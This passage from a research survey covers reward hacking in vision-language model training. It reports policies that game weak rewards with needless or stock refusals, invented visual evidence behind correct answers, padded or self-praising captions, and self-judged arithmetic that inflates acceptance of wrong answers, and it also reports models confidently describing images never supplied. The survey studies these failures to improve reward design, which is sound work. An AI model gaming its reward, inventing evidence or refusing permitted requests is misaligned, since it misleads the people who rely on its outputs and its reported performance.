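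The corrected answer improved accuracy by about 2.6 to 9.8 points for all eight models that Zou and colleagues tested. It roughly doubled the judging time in a test with one of them. Models with better vision generally gained more, but GPT-4o still did worse than chance when the less informative answer was better. The judge writes the correction itself, so a convincing false detail can remain in it. Even when the correction was accurate, the judge sometimes chose the wrong candidate.

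*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* found mixed results from telling newer judges to answer the question before judging, a remedy researchers have also tried in arithmetic. Across 10 judges, this raised the rejection rate for wrong answers with persuasive explanations by an average of 13% in relative terms, while an instruction to judge conservatively raised it by 25%. The effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one judge to a loss of 1.0 for another, so a developer would have to test it on the model in use.

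In *MJ1* (2026), the judge first describes the images, then breaks the candidates into claims and checks each claim against its description. The description comes first because a model pays less attention to the images as its own text grows longer, so a verdict at the end of a long analysis may depend little on them.

Park and colleagues trained the judge itself. They took about 3,000 correct responses and made two worse versions of each, one with a false visual detail and one with both a false detail and bad reasoning. The judge ranked the three, and they used GRPO to reward it for rankings closer to the intended order. This required no human labels because the intended order followed from how each response had been altered. The trained version of Flex-Judge made errors in 14.3% of the tests with a false visual detail, down from 23.5%.

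Ordinary training data might have achieved some of this. In a separate comparison, Flex-Judge's correlation with human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.454 after training on existing preference pairs, and to 0.476 with the altered responses and the ranking reward. However, that comparison measured overall agreement with human scores, not detection of false visual details.

### Descriptions of images that were never there

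Several of these remedies have the judge write about the image before it gives a verdict, which works only if the writing is based on the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) showed that models readily describe images they haven't been given. It tested models including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, without attaching any image. More than 60% of the time, on average, the models described visual details without expressing any doubt. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

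Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect and distinguish it from hallucination about an image the model was given. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, its answers described diseases more often than normal findings. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

The models also answered many benchmark questions correctly without images. Across six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Lucky guesses inflate this ratio, as *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) demonstrates with a 3-billion-parameter model. On two benchmarks, that model appeared to keep 83% and 85% of its accuracy without images, but only 27% and 66% after a correction for chance. A rough version of the same correction lowers GPT-5.1's ratio on three of Asadi and colleagues'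 multiple-choice benchmarks from 63–71% to about 45–57%, which is still substantial.

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model, which cannot take images as input, on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The result reflects patterns in the benchmark's questions more than medical knowledge, but a reader could not have told from the explanations that the model had no access to the X-rays.

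Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the way such models are trained. A model learns to predict the answer A from the question Q and the image V. The best model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it by exactly

I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When the question nearly gives the answer away, this quantity is close to zero, and training hardly favours the model that looks. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to object to one.

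Ahmed and colleagues added such cases to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response. Their models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of questions with blank or wrong images before training, and to 3–18% after. But the training also made the models sometimes refuse when the image was fine. In four training runs of one model, this happened with 3.5–25% of valid images.

A model may also fail to use an image it has. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. A simple classifier could tell these responses from ones where the model needed the image, using the internal activations of two open models. On matched pairs of responses about the same image, where chance is 50%, it was right 57–75% of the time using the residual stream (the running state that each layer updates),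 and 81% of the time in one test using activations from the attention layers. The labels are only a proxy for whether the model used the image, since a model that used it could still give the answer it would have guessed. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some of these responses come from patterns in the text and others from a false internal picture, though they have not shown that these are separate causes.

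A fluent description of an image is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image, whether the model is a debater or a judge explaining its verdict. If such a judge's verdicts serve as a training reward, the policy may be rewarded for details that nobody checks. Asadi and colleagues recommend comparing a model's output with and without the image. A developer can do this for a judge by swapping in a blank or unrelated image and seeing which verdicts change. If a judge accepts "the car is red" whether the photograph shows a red car, a blue car or nothing, its approval is no evidence of the car's colour.

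## Vision-language models trained on rewards that cannot check the image

In the last two sections, the judges mostly scored answers that had not come from models trained on those judges' scores. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models on rewards that could not check the image, or could check it only crudely, and measured how the models' responses changed.

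In Yao and colleagues' main task, a model sees an image and a question and has to decide whether to answer or to refuse because an answer could be harmful. They used four sizes of Qwen3-VL (2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters). Each model first imitated about 2,400 example responses, then trained with GRPO on 649 questions, 415 harmless and 234 risky. Another model had assigned the risk labels and written a reference response to each question.

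### What the three rewards pay for

The first reward uses the risk label and searches the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" to detect refusals, so an honest "I cannot read the sign" counts as one. On a risky question, it gives 3 points for refusing and deducts 3 for answering. On a harmless one, it gives 1.5 for answering and deducts 1.5 for refusing. It does not check whether the answer is correct, and it deducts 0.01 points per word, so a short, empty answer to a harmless question scores higher than a full and accurate one.

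The policy doesn't see the risk label and has to guess it. If a question is risky with probability p, refusing has an expected reward of 3p − 1.5(1 − p), and answering has the same value with the opposite sign. Refusing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above one third. Since 36% of the training questions were risky, a policy that could not tell risky questions from safe ones would do best by refusing everything.

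The second reward gives this decision less weight and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as the reference response:

3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response).

A response that contains a quarter of the words, including common ones like "the", gets half the points. This reward doesn't use the image either. Leaving the word match aside, the probability above which refusing scores higher than answering rises only from 33% to 36%, so any improvement on these questions probably comes from the word match.

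The third reward keeps all this and adds a keyword check for visual evidence. For each image, a model had listed about 19 visible objects, attributes and actions. The reward adds up to 0.75 points for mentioning them and deducts up to 1.6 for words found in neither the list nor the reference response. A policy can satisfy this check by naming a car without saying anything true about it. The reward also deducts as much for a true detail missing from both texts as for an invented one.

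### How often the trained models failed

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the trained models' responses to 320 new questions. It had access to the image, the risk label and the reference response. It mainly counted needless refusals, stock refusals and generic or irrelevant answers as hacking. The reward hacking rate is the percentage of responses it classified as hacking.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
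|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form and refusal only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus match with the reference | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Plus keyword check for visual evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Training models to match the reference helped at every size, and larger models failed less often under every reward. Some of the improvement from matching may come from the evaluation, because the evaluator also read a reference response and penalised models for being less helpful than that reference. This favours a policy trained to resemble such references.

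The hacking rate includes failures that a model already had before reinforcement learning. To find the ones that training encouraged, Yao and colleagues define a newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among only the questions where the trained model's response receives a higher reward than the earlier model's. If this rate exceeds the overall hacking rate, failures are more common where the reward went up than where it didn't. Yao and colleagues report this pattern for the 2B and 32B models under both the first and second rewards, with a smaller difference under the second.

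They conclude that training created new failures. The rate alone can't establish that, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response had also failed. Suppose a model refused a harmless question both before and after training, but more briefly the second time. The first reward would rise slightly, and the old failure would count as a newly rewarded one.

A direct comparison of the two responses better supports the conclusion. The evaluator scored each response from 0 to 10. Under the first reward, the average score fell by 0.98 points for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model, and 54.9% of the 32B model's responses got worse. Under the second reward, the average rose by between 0.01 and 0.48 points at every model size, but 26–42% of responses still got worse.

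In a separate stress test, the reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the question. Yao and colleagues compared GRPO with two other algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, while with DAPO it fell from 67.2% for the 2B model to 45.5% for the 8B model. They recommend GRPO when a reward is unreliable. But GRPO was the slowest to raise the reward for the 2B model, so it may have needed more training to exploit the flaw as fully.

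### Was the evidence check bad, or only its judge?

The keyword check probably makes hacking slightly more common. It raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, or about 7 to 11 of the 320 questions. Any one of these four differences could be due to chance, but all of them are increases. On a larger test set that included questions of uncertain risk, the 2B model's rate also rose, from 30.6% to 36.7%.

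Yao and colleagues also tried a vision-language model as the evidence judge for questions about charts. The judge looked at the image and decided whether it supported the response's main claims. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the reliability of the check matters, not the amount of visual information in the reward, and say that they varied only the checker.

The task also varied. Chart questions usually have a definite answer, while the safety questions call for a free-form response and a judgement about whether to refuse. The hacking rate without any evidence check was much lower on charts. The two checks also fed into the reward differently, since only the keyword version had a separate penalty for unlisted words. Separating these influences would require running both checks on both tasks.

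Another difficulty is that Qwen3-VL-235B both rewarded visual evidence during chart training and evaluated the results. The policy could have learned to produce what that model scores well, which would lower the measured hacking rate even if its descriptions were no more accurate. The evaluator was also instructed to check for refusals and generic answers, not invented visual details, so the hacking rate hardly measures what an evidence check is meant to prevent. Yao and colleagues had no large-scale human labels to compare with the evaluator's verdicts, and a judge that has the image may make little use of it.

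The conclusion is still plausible, because the keyword check has obvious flaws that a competent reader of the image would avoid. But a 1.5-point drop on another task, measured by the same judge that supplied the reward, is weak evidence for it.

### Right answers with invented evidence

In Yao and colleagues' main example, the trained model answers a question about a chart correctly but cites visual evidence that isn't in the chart. They call this evidence hacking but don't report how often it happened. A reward based only on the final answer gives this response the same score as one with accurate evidence, so training reinforces the invented evidence too.

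In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems, with a reward for the correct final answer and the required format. Three annotators then read the model's solutions to 50 problems and marked those that misdescribed something essential in the image.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, image read correctly | 19 | 23 |
| Right answer, image misread | 11 | 15 |
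| Wrong answer, image read correctly | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, image misread | 17 | 11 |

Training raised the number of correct answers from 30 to 38, but the number of correct image readings rose only from 22 to 24. Half of the net gain in correct answers came with a misread image. In one case, the model referred to a nonexistent right triangle and still reached the correct answer. The share of correct answers with misreadings rose from 37% to 39%, which means little in such a small sample, but it is clearer that answers improved far more than image readings.

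Models can learn a lot from such a reward without seeing real images during training. *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports an experiment that replaced every training image with a plain grey one. When tested with real images, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 52% as much as it did when trained on real images, and a 7-billion-parameter model gained 78% as much. The smaller model's gain was about as large on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer, so better formatting alone doesn't explain it.

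In two longer runs with real images, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44–45%, while the model got worse at locating a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates. Each test of this skill pairs the same question with two slightly different images, and the model has to answer correctly for both, so it can't succeed by ignoring the image. It solved 45.5% of these pairs before training and about 41% after.

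The same work offers a remedy that changes the questions but not the reward. In one example, the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. A second version of the plot has that point moved sideways, so the same question has a different answer. After training on such questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a matched comparison after 30 steps, training on grey images gave almost none of this gain. Rewards based on an answer key can therefore train a model to use the image if the questions can't be answered without it, but such questions are easier to create for synthetic plots than for ordinary photographs.

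A policy can also exploit a reward that scores locations instead of words. Wang and colleagues describe models that raise their score for locating an object by drawing a box around the entire image or shrinking the box to a single pixel.

### When a video model stops watching

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) tracked a similar problem over the course of training. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos, with 90% of the reward for the correct answer and 10% for the required format. At intervals, the model answered a separate set of 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events, once with the original video and once with its frames shuffled. Xu's "visual-hacking score" is the share of answers that stay the same. A high score suggests that the model is not using the order of the frames.

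The score was about 75–78% until step 16, then rose sharply, mostly between steps 16 and 24, and levelled off at about 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. The model was insensitive to shuffling on most questions from the start, and training made it more so. A high score doesn't prove that the model had stopped using the video, because the individual frames remained visible. If one frame shows a full glass and another shows it broken, a careful viewer can infer the order even after shuffling.

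Xu next penalized the model whenever it answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. The table shows the results after the score had levelled off, as percentages of all questions. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Penalty strength | Same answer after shuffling | Correct on original video | Correct, and same after shuffling | Correct, but different after shuffling |
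|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 |

Xu interprets the lost accuracy as guesses that the penalty removed, leaving answers based on the video. The penalty suggests a less favourable explanation, because it can reward wrong answers more than correct ones. At strength 1, a correct answer that stays the same when the video is shuffled earns 0 points, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The model therefore gains by answering wrongly when it would otherwise be correct on both the original and shuffled videos. Correct answers that depended on the order rose by 13 points between the weakest and strongest settings, but other correct answers fell by 40. The penalty also uses the same kind of shuffling as the score, so a lower score is partly what training directly rewarded. A model could lower the score by recognising a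 shuffled video and changing its answer. A test with a different disturbance, such as blank frames, would be more convincing.

The timing experiment applied the penalty at strength 1 for 50 steps, starting from different points in the unpenalised run. The score ended at 60% when the penalty began before the sharp rise, and stayed around 78–88% when it began after the score had levelled off. Xu concludes that early intervention works much better. But starting early did not prevent the problem in the run that had this penalty from the first step, where the score climbed to 89% before falling to 67%. The penalty may simply need more than 50 steps when it starts late. The whole study covers only one model and one form of penalty.

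### Giving the reward model written facts

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to a vision-language model, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They trained a reward model on 10,000 human comparisons of responses about images, in which people were asked to choose the response with fewer hallucinations. The reward model received the image as input, but it had started from a vision-language model with the same tendency to hallucinate as the policy, and it sometimes missed details the policy had invented. The policy learned to raise its reward by writing longer responses, which tended to contain more hallucinations.

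Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model written facts about the image during both training and use. For many images, these were five human-written captions. If the policy described a dog and all the captions described an empty street, the reward model could compare the description with the captions instead of relying on its own vision. The captions help less with small details, which their writers may not have mentioned.

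Ordinary RLHF raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's general quality score from 86.3 to 93.4 but left its score on a hallucination test unchanged at 1.8. With the added facts, the scores were 94.1 and 2.1. This version, LLaVA-RLHF, also included penalties for length and for contradicting known answers, so the captions may account for only part of the improvement. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on the hallucination test, and a length penalty encourages short answers. On a separate test of whether models correctly identify which objects are present, the score fell slightly, from 82.7 to 81.5.

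Later work developed the idea in several ways besides testing whether a text-only reader can answer questions from a description. Xiao and colleagues replaced general captions with the facts needed to solve each problem, such as the length of a line in a diagram. They extracted these facts from correct solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A text-only judge then rewarded the policy for the share of them that its solution stated accurately. When 100 problems were checked, the extracted facts were free of errors in 96.

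Adding the facts to the reward raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks by about 1.3 points, from 51.7% to 53.0%. Both of these runs included a penalty for repetition, which was introduced because rewarding the facts encouraged the policy to repeat itself. With a reward for answers and format alone, the average was 50.6%. The reward for facts does not directly penalise extra false claims, so a policy could state every listed fact, add a triangle that is not in the image and still get the full reward for perception.

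Xiao and colleagues also tried the approach that Yao and colleagues recommend, with a judge (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) that saw the image instead of the written facts. The reward rose quickly and levelled off after about 100 steps. From then on, the policy's training accuracy stayed below that of the version with written facts. The benchmark average was 51.0%. This counts against a general rule that a vision-language judge makes visual rewards safe, although Yao and colleagues' judge was newer and much larger.

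A text-only judge with the facts could also fail. When Xiao and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters, the reward again rose early, and the trained policy did worse than the original model on two benchmarks. Randomly reversing 20% of the stronger judge's verdicts did less damage. The average fell to 51.5%, which removed the benefit of giving the judge the facts but did not make the policy worse than the original. This fits Lambert's point about random and consistent errors.

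Other researchers reward the quality of the description itself. *Ground What You See* (2026) added a caption reward, which raised three benchmark scores by a little over 2 points each. In two systems for training captioning models, the judge uses a reference caption to decide what to check and the image to settle disagreements. In *VCap* (2026), the judge counts an omission only if the image supports the missing fact, and a contradiction only if the policy's description conflicts with the image. An error in the reference caption should therefore not lower the reward for an accurate description.

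*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses a similar comparison and acknowledges its limits. The judge may miss anything the reference caption leaves out, and the method needs a strong vision-language judge to resolve each difference correctly. During development, the policy also found shortcuts in the scoring. Extra penalties reduced these shortcuts but did not rule them out.

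## Image descriptions scored by whether a text-only reader can answer questions

In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to write image captions. A text-only model used each caption to answer multiple-choice questions about the image, and the reward was the share of its answers that matched an answer key. Like the judge in Adhikari and Lapata's debates, the text-only model couldn't see the image, but its opinion of the caption had no effect on the reward.

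### How CapRL scores a caption

The policy, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, receives an image and an instruction to describe it. It does not see the questions. It writes a group of captions, and for each one the reader, a 3-billion-parameter language model, answers questions drawn at random from the set for that image. The options appear in a new order each time, because the reader tends to favour certain positions. The caption's reward is

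number of correct answers ÷ number of questions asked,

and the policy trains on these rewards with GRPO.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote five questions per image and the answer key. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then tried each question several times with the image and several times without it. Xing and colleagues kept the questions that it usually got right with the image and usually got wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images.

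The method needs few questions. In a test with 20,000 images, one question per image raised the reader's accuracy on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 48.0%, and three questions raised it to 48.5%. Few questions are probably enough because the policy isn't given the question when it describes the image, so it has to describe anything a question might cover.

### A worked example

Suppose a photograph shows a woman at a market stall with three crates of apples and a grey dog under the table. A model writes three captions:

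- **Plain:** "A woman stands at a market stall with three crates of apples. A grey dog lies under the table."
- **Vivid:** "At a market stall, a woman sells apples from three crates while a ginger cat sleeps under the table, its tail curled round one leg."
- **Silent:** "A woman stands at a market stall with three crates of apples."

A judge that rates caption quality without seeing the photograph has no reason to doubt that the cat is there, and may prefer the vivid caption for its detail. The question test has four questions with four options each, and three of them are about the fruit, the number of crates and the place. The fourth is about either which animal is under the table or who is at the stall. All the scores below are invented.

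| Caption | Judge of quality (out of 10) | Question test, animal included | Question test, animal left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vivid, with a false detail | 9 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Silent about the animal | 5 | 0.81 on average | 1.00 |

The silent caption averages 0.81 in the third column because the reader has to guess the animal and is right one time in four. The vivid caption scores lower because the reader relies on its false detail and picks the cat. When no question is about the animal, the false detail does not lower the score.

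A reader that accepts a false claim in a caption picks the wrong option, and the policy loses reward, whereas a debate judge that accepts a false claim rewards the model that made it. The reader doesn't have to be sceptical, or even very capable, because the answer key supplies the ground truth and the reader only has to report what the caption implies.

The policy in this example also has an incentive to guess. If it names an animal and is right with probability p, the reader answers correctly with probability p, assuming that a false name always leads the reader to a wrong option. The reader is right a quarter of the time if the policy leaves the animal out, so naming one raises the expected reward whenever p is above 25%. A policy that is only 30% sure of a detail gains on average by stating it as fact, although 70% of such details would be false.

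### More detail, with about as many errors per claim

Xing and colleagues tested the captions on 11 benchmarks, again by having a text-only model answer questions from them. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, matching the model's accuracy with captions from the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

They also trained two policies using scores from vision-language judges. UnifiedReward gave short captions higher scores, and the policy trained on it wrote shorter and shorter captions until it produced only ":description". Accuracy fell to 38.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B favored long captions, so its policy learned to add irrelevant passages, some of them praising the caption itself. That policy reached only 42.5% accuracy.

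Both judges were small, so a better one might not fail this way. *Vero* (2026) describes similar self-praise in early training runs, and strict instructions to the judge stopped it. *VCap* uses a judge that sees the image and a reference caption. Its policy never trained on questions, but a text-only model answered questions from its captions about as well as from CapRL's.

CapRL's 8.4-point gain was measured on a test that closely resembles the reward, using a fine-tuned version of the reader from training. The captions also helped in a more independent test, as training data for other vision-language models. When Xing and colleagues replaced the captions in two existing datasets with CapRL's and kept the images the same, average accuracy on 12 benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 58.7% with one dataset and from 57.1% to 59.9% with the other.

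None of these results measure hallucination directly. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and compared how much the captions covered with how much of what they claimed was correct. The image model started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the video model from Qwen3-VL-4B. The figures are percentages before and after training.

| Test | Coverage | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
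| Images (HAT) | 59.3 → 73.7 | 79.3 → 80.5 |
| Video (Dream-1K) | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| Actions in video (CaReBench) | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
| Objects in video (CaReBench) | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

Coverage rose in every test, but correctness barely changed for images and fell by 7 to 11 points for video. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall partly to occasional hallucinations and partly to true details missing from the reference captions. The second explanation is plausible, because a short reference can make an accurate long caption look wrong. But correctness also fell on Dream-1K, where they had used denser references and relaxed the matching to allow for plausible extra details.

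*CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CapRL's image model by splitting its captions into single claims and having vision-language models check each claim against the image. The model scored 66.9 for correctness, compared with 67.8 for the model it started from. Together with the small rise in Yang and colleagues' test, this suggests that the proportion of false claims in image captions stayed about the same, so a caption that makes more claims would also contain more false ones.

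When Tang and colleagues trained on a question reward, correctness dropped markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising. They think the policy had learned to write descriptions that answered the questions but invented details that no question covered, like the cat in the last column of the example. In their comparison of rewards, the question reward alone raised correctness by 1.3 points on charts but lowered it by 0.4 points on a benchmark of reading text in images.

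### Penalising what no question covers

A policy that can't see the questions can write longer captions to cover more of them. Without a length limit, Yang and colleagues' captions kept growing, and over 30% became so long that they were cut off. They added a length reward that stays at its maximum up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. The captions became shorter, and the reader answered questions about as well. A length limit discourages padding, but a short caption can still include invented details.

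Tang and colleagues instead added a second reward, based on a vision-language model's check of the caption's claims against the image. Both rewards are needed. With the claim check alone, correctness on the text-reading benchmark rose from 82.3 to 83.6, but the reader's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 40.5%, since a policy can avoid errors by leaving details out. With both rewards, correctness was 83.1 and the reader's accuracy was 55.3%.

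Across nine benchmarks, however, both rewards together raised correctness only from 70.2 to 70.6. One possible reason is that the model checking the claims was Qwen3-VL-2B, which was also the policy's starting point, so it would probably overlook many of the policy's misreadings. The check also makes the reward depend directly on a judge's verdict again, with the weaknesses of judges that have the image but make little use of it.

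*EVA-Cap* (2026) found a similar trade-off in video captioning, with a reward for covering the events in a reference caption. Adding a reward for precision reduced the total amount of hallucination, but the captions became shorter and left more out. Hallucinations per 1,000 tokens rose slightly, from 8.1 to 8.9, so the total fell only because the captions were shorter.

### Vision-SR1: answering from one's own description

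Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, used one model as both writer and reader. Each training step has two passes:

1. The model sees the image and the question. It writes a description that should contain everything needed to answer, then its reasoning and an answer. It earns 1 point if the answer matches the key.
2. The same model sees only the question and its description, and answers again. It earns 1 point for the description if this answer matches the key.

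Both passes also earn a small reward for following the required format. The training procedure calculates a separate advantage for each pass and weights the two equally. *Visionary-R1* (2025) had used a similar caption reward, but added it to the answer reward. Li and colleagues kept the two rewards separate so that the policy could learn whether the description or the answer had earned the reward.

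They trained three models on about 47,000 questions from 24 existing datasets, covering mathematics, science and general images. As a baseline, they trained the same models on the same questions, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average covers seven benchmarks, including HallusionBench, the benchmark of misleading images.

| Model | Test | Before training | Answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
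|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Seven benchmarks | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | HallusionBench | 27.1 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Seven benchmarks | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HallusionBench | 51.7 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | Seven benchmarks | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | HallusionBench | 71.9 | 74.3 | 75.6 |

For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement came from the answer reward, and the description reward added 1.5 to 1.7 points to the average. For MiMo-VL, the description reward added 3.5 points, more than the answer reward did. The large gains on HallusionBench warrant some caution. Its questions are yes-or-no, so the 3-billion-parameter model's 27.1% before training is far below what guessing would give, and that model may often have failed to give a usable answer. HallusionBench also scores only the answers, not the descriptions that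 come with them.

Li and colleagues came closer to measuring the descriptions with their "language shortcut rate", the share of responses with a correct answer but a description from which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not work out that answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report an average of 9.8% with the description reward and 10.1% without it, but a plain average of the seven benchmark figures they list is 8.7% in both cases. For the smaller model, the plain average fell from 9.1% to 8.4% with the reward. The reward had little effect on the problem it was meant to address, at least by this measure.

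An outside comparison also gave unimpressive results. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested the published Vision-SR1 models on eight benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 44.9%, compared with 42.5% for its starting model and 45.5% for a model they had trained with an ordinary answer reward. The 3-billion-parameter version beat its counterpart by 0.8 points. The training questions differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description reward.

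### Descriptions that contain the answer

CapRL's policy writes its caption before anyone asks a question, whereas Vision-SR1's policy is given the question first. This lets it focus on the relevant details, but it can also write the answer into the description. If the question is how many crates there are, writing "the answer is three" lets the reader answer correctly without any description of the image. Li and colleagues call a description faithful if it leads to the correct answer, but a false description can do that too. For example, describing a picture of two dogs and a cat as two cats and a dog still gives the right number of animals.

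Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, rewarded a policy for writing question-specific captions that let a separate language model answer correctly. The policy began solving the problems instead of describing the images, and its captioning did not improve. The researchers then deducted points whenever the language model answered correctly but the policy's text contained no caption. The policy model itself decided whether a caption was present, so the penalty depends on the model it is meant to restrain.

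Miao and colleagues trained one model in two roles, an Observer that writes a caption of the image for a given question and a Solver that answers the question. A separate language model checks whether the caption gives the answer away. If it does, the Observer's reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is the share of the Solver's attempts that are correct. The Solver does not see the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps. When it had the image too early, it tended to ignore the caption, so the reward depended little on what the caption said.

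With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.6% on the eight benchmarks, 4.1 points higher than with the ordinary answer reward. On one mathematics benchmark, training with it cut perception errors by 39.2%, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary reward. These results are better evidence than Vision-SR1's that rewarding useful descriptions can improve perception, though the method also changed how the model learned to answer.

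### When the questions or the key are wrong

A question that the reader can answer without the caption rewards good and bad captions alike. To test the effect, Xing and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 examples that their filter had rejected, and it scored 1.1 points lower on average than one trained on accepted examples. They note that the filter was strict and that many rejected questions gave away little, so questions that give away more could do more harm. The filter also depends on what a 3-billion-parameter model can guess, and a more knowledgeable reader could guess more answers.

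Errors in the key are harder to notice. In CapRL, the key comes from Qwen2.5-VL-72B's reading of the image, and a model from the same family checked it. If both mistake the grey dog for a cat, the question passes the filter with "cat" as its correct answer. Reward then shifts from the plain caption to the vivid one. If the larger model makes such a mistake consistently, the policy learns to repeat it. Yang and colleagues later drew their questions from several models, including Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Flash, to reduce the bias of any one of them, but this helps only where those models make different mistakes.

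## Arithmetic answers judged without an answer key

CapRL needs an answer key, even if a model writes it. A developer without a key can ask a model to judge whether each answer is right. School arithmetic should suit this kind of judge, because the question contains all the numbers the judge needs to work out the answer itself. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested what a policy learns from the judge's verdicts.

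### A model that marks its own work

The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with single-number answers. In the main runs, Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the judge. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then read each answer with its working and scored it from 0 to 1. Answers that scored 0.5 or higher counted as accepted. Zhou then trained the policy with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question.

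The judge's instructions were to grade strictly and solve the problem independently. But it could write at most 256 tokens and had to return only two scores and an explanation, which left little room to work out the problem.

Zhou also restricted the policy by turning off its reasoning mode and asking only for a final answer and a trace of the working, with the answer listed first. A model that writes the answer first can't use the working to find it, which may be why only 20.9% of the policy's answers were right.

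Zhou audited the policy against the hidden answer key by having it answer the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set before and after training. A program compared each final number with the correct one.

### Acceptance rose and accuracy did not

Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones. The acceptance identity from the first section gives the total:

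0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716.

Before any training, the judge therefore accepted 71.6% of all answers, and more than two-thirds of those were wrong. Small judges often err by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), such errors made up 60–65% of the mistakes by the three best small judges, though that share also depends on how many wrong answers the judges saw.

After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers, while accuracy was still about 20%. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy grew from 51 to 74 points. Discrimination, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, fell from 0.31 to 0.06. These figures imply that the judge now accepted about 93% of wrong answers and 99% of right ones.

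The control policy, which Zhou rewarded using the answer key, did not show this inflation, so the judge's verdicts caused it. But the control's accuracy rose by only 3 points, so this recipe taught the policy very little arithmetic even with perfect verdicts. The flat accuracy under the judge is therefore weak evidence that bad verdicts prevented learning, and the growth in accepted errors is the stronger result.

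The problem also occurred in larger models. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs on a slightly easier subset of 128 questions.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accepted after | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.0 | 15.9 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.5 | 29.9 | 90.9 | 60.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 95.1 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
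| Qwen3-14B | 42.2 | 39.1 | 92.2 | 53.1 | 60.9 |

The last column follows from the acceptance identity. If a is the accuracy, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

gap = a × t + (1 − a) × f − a = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t).

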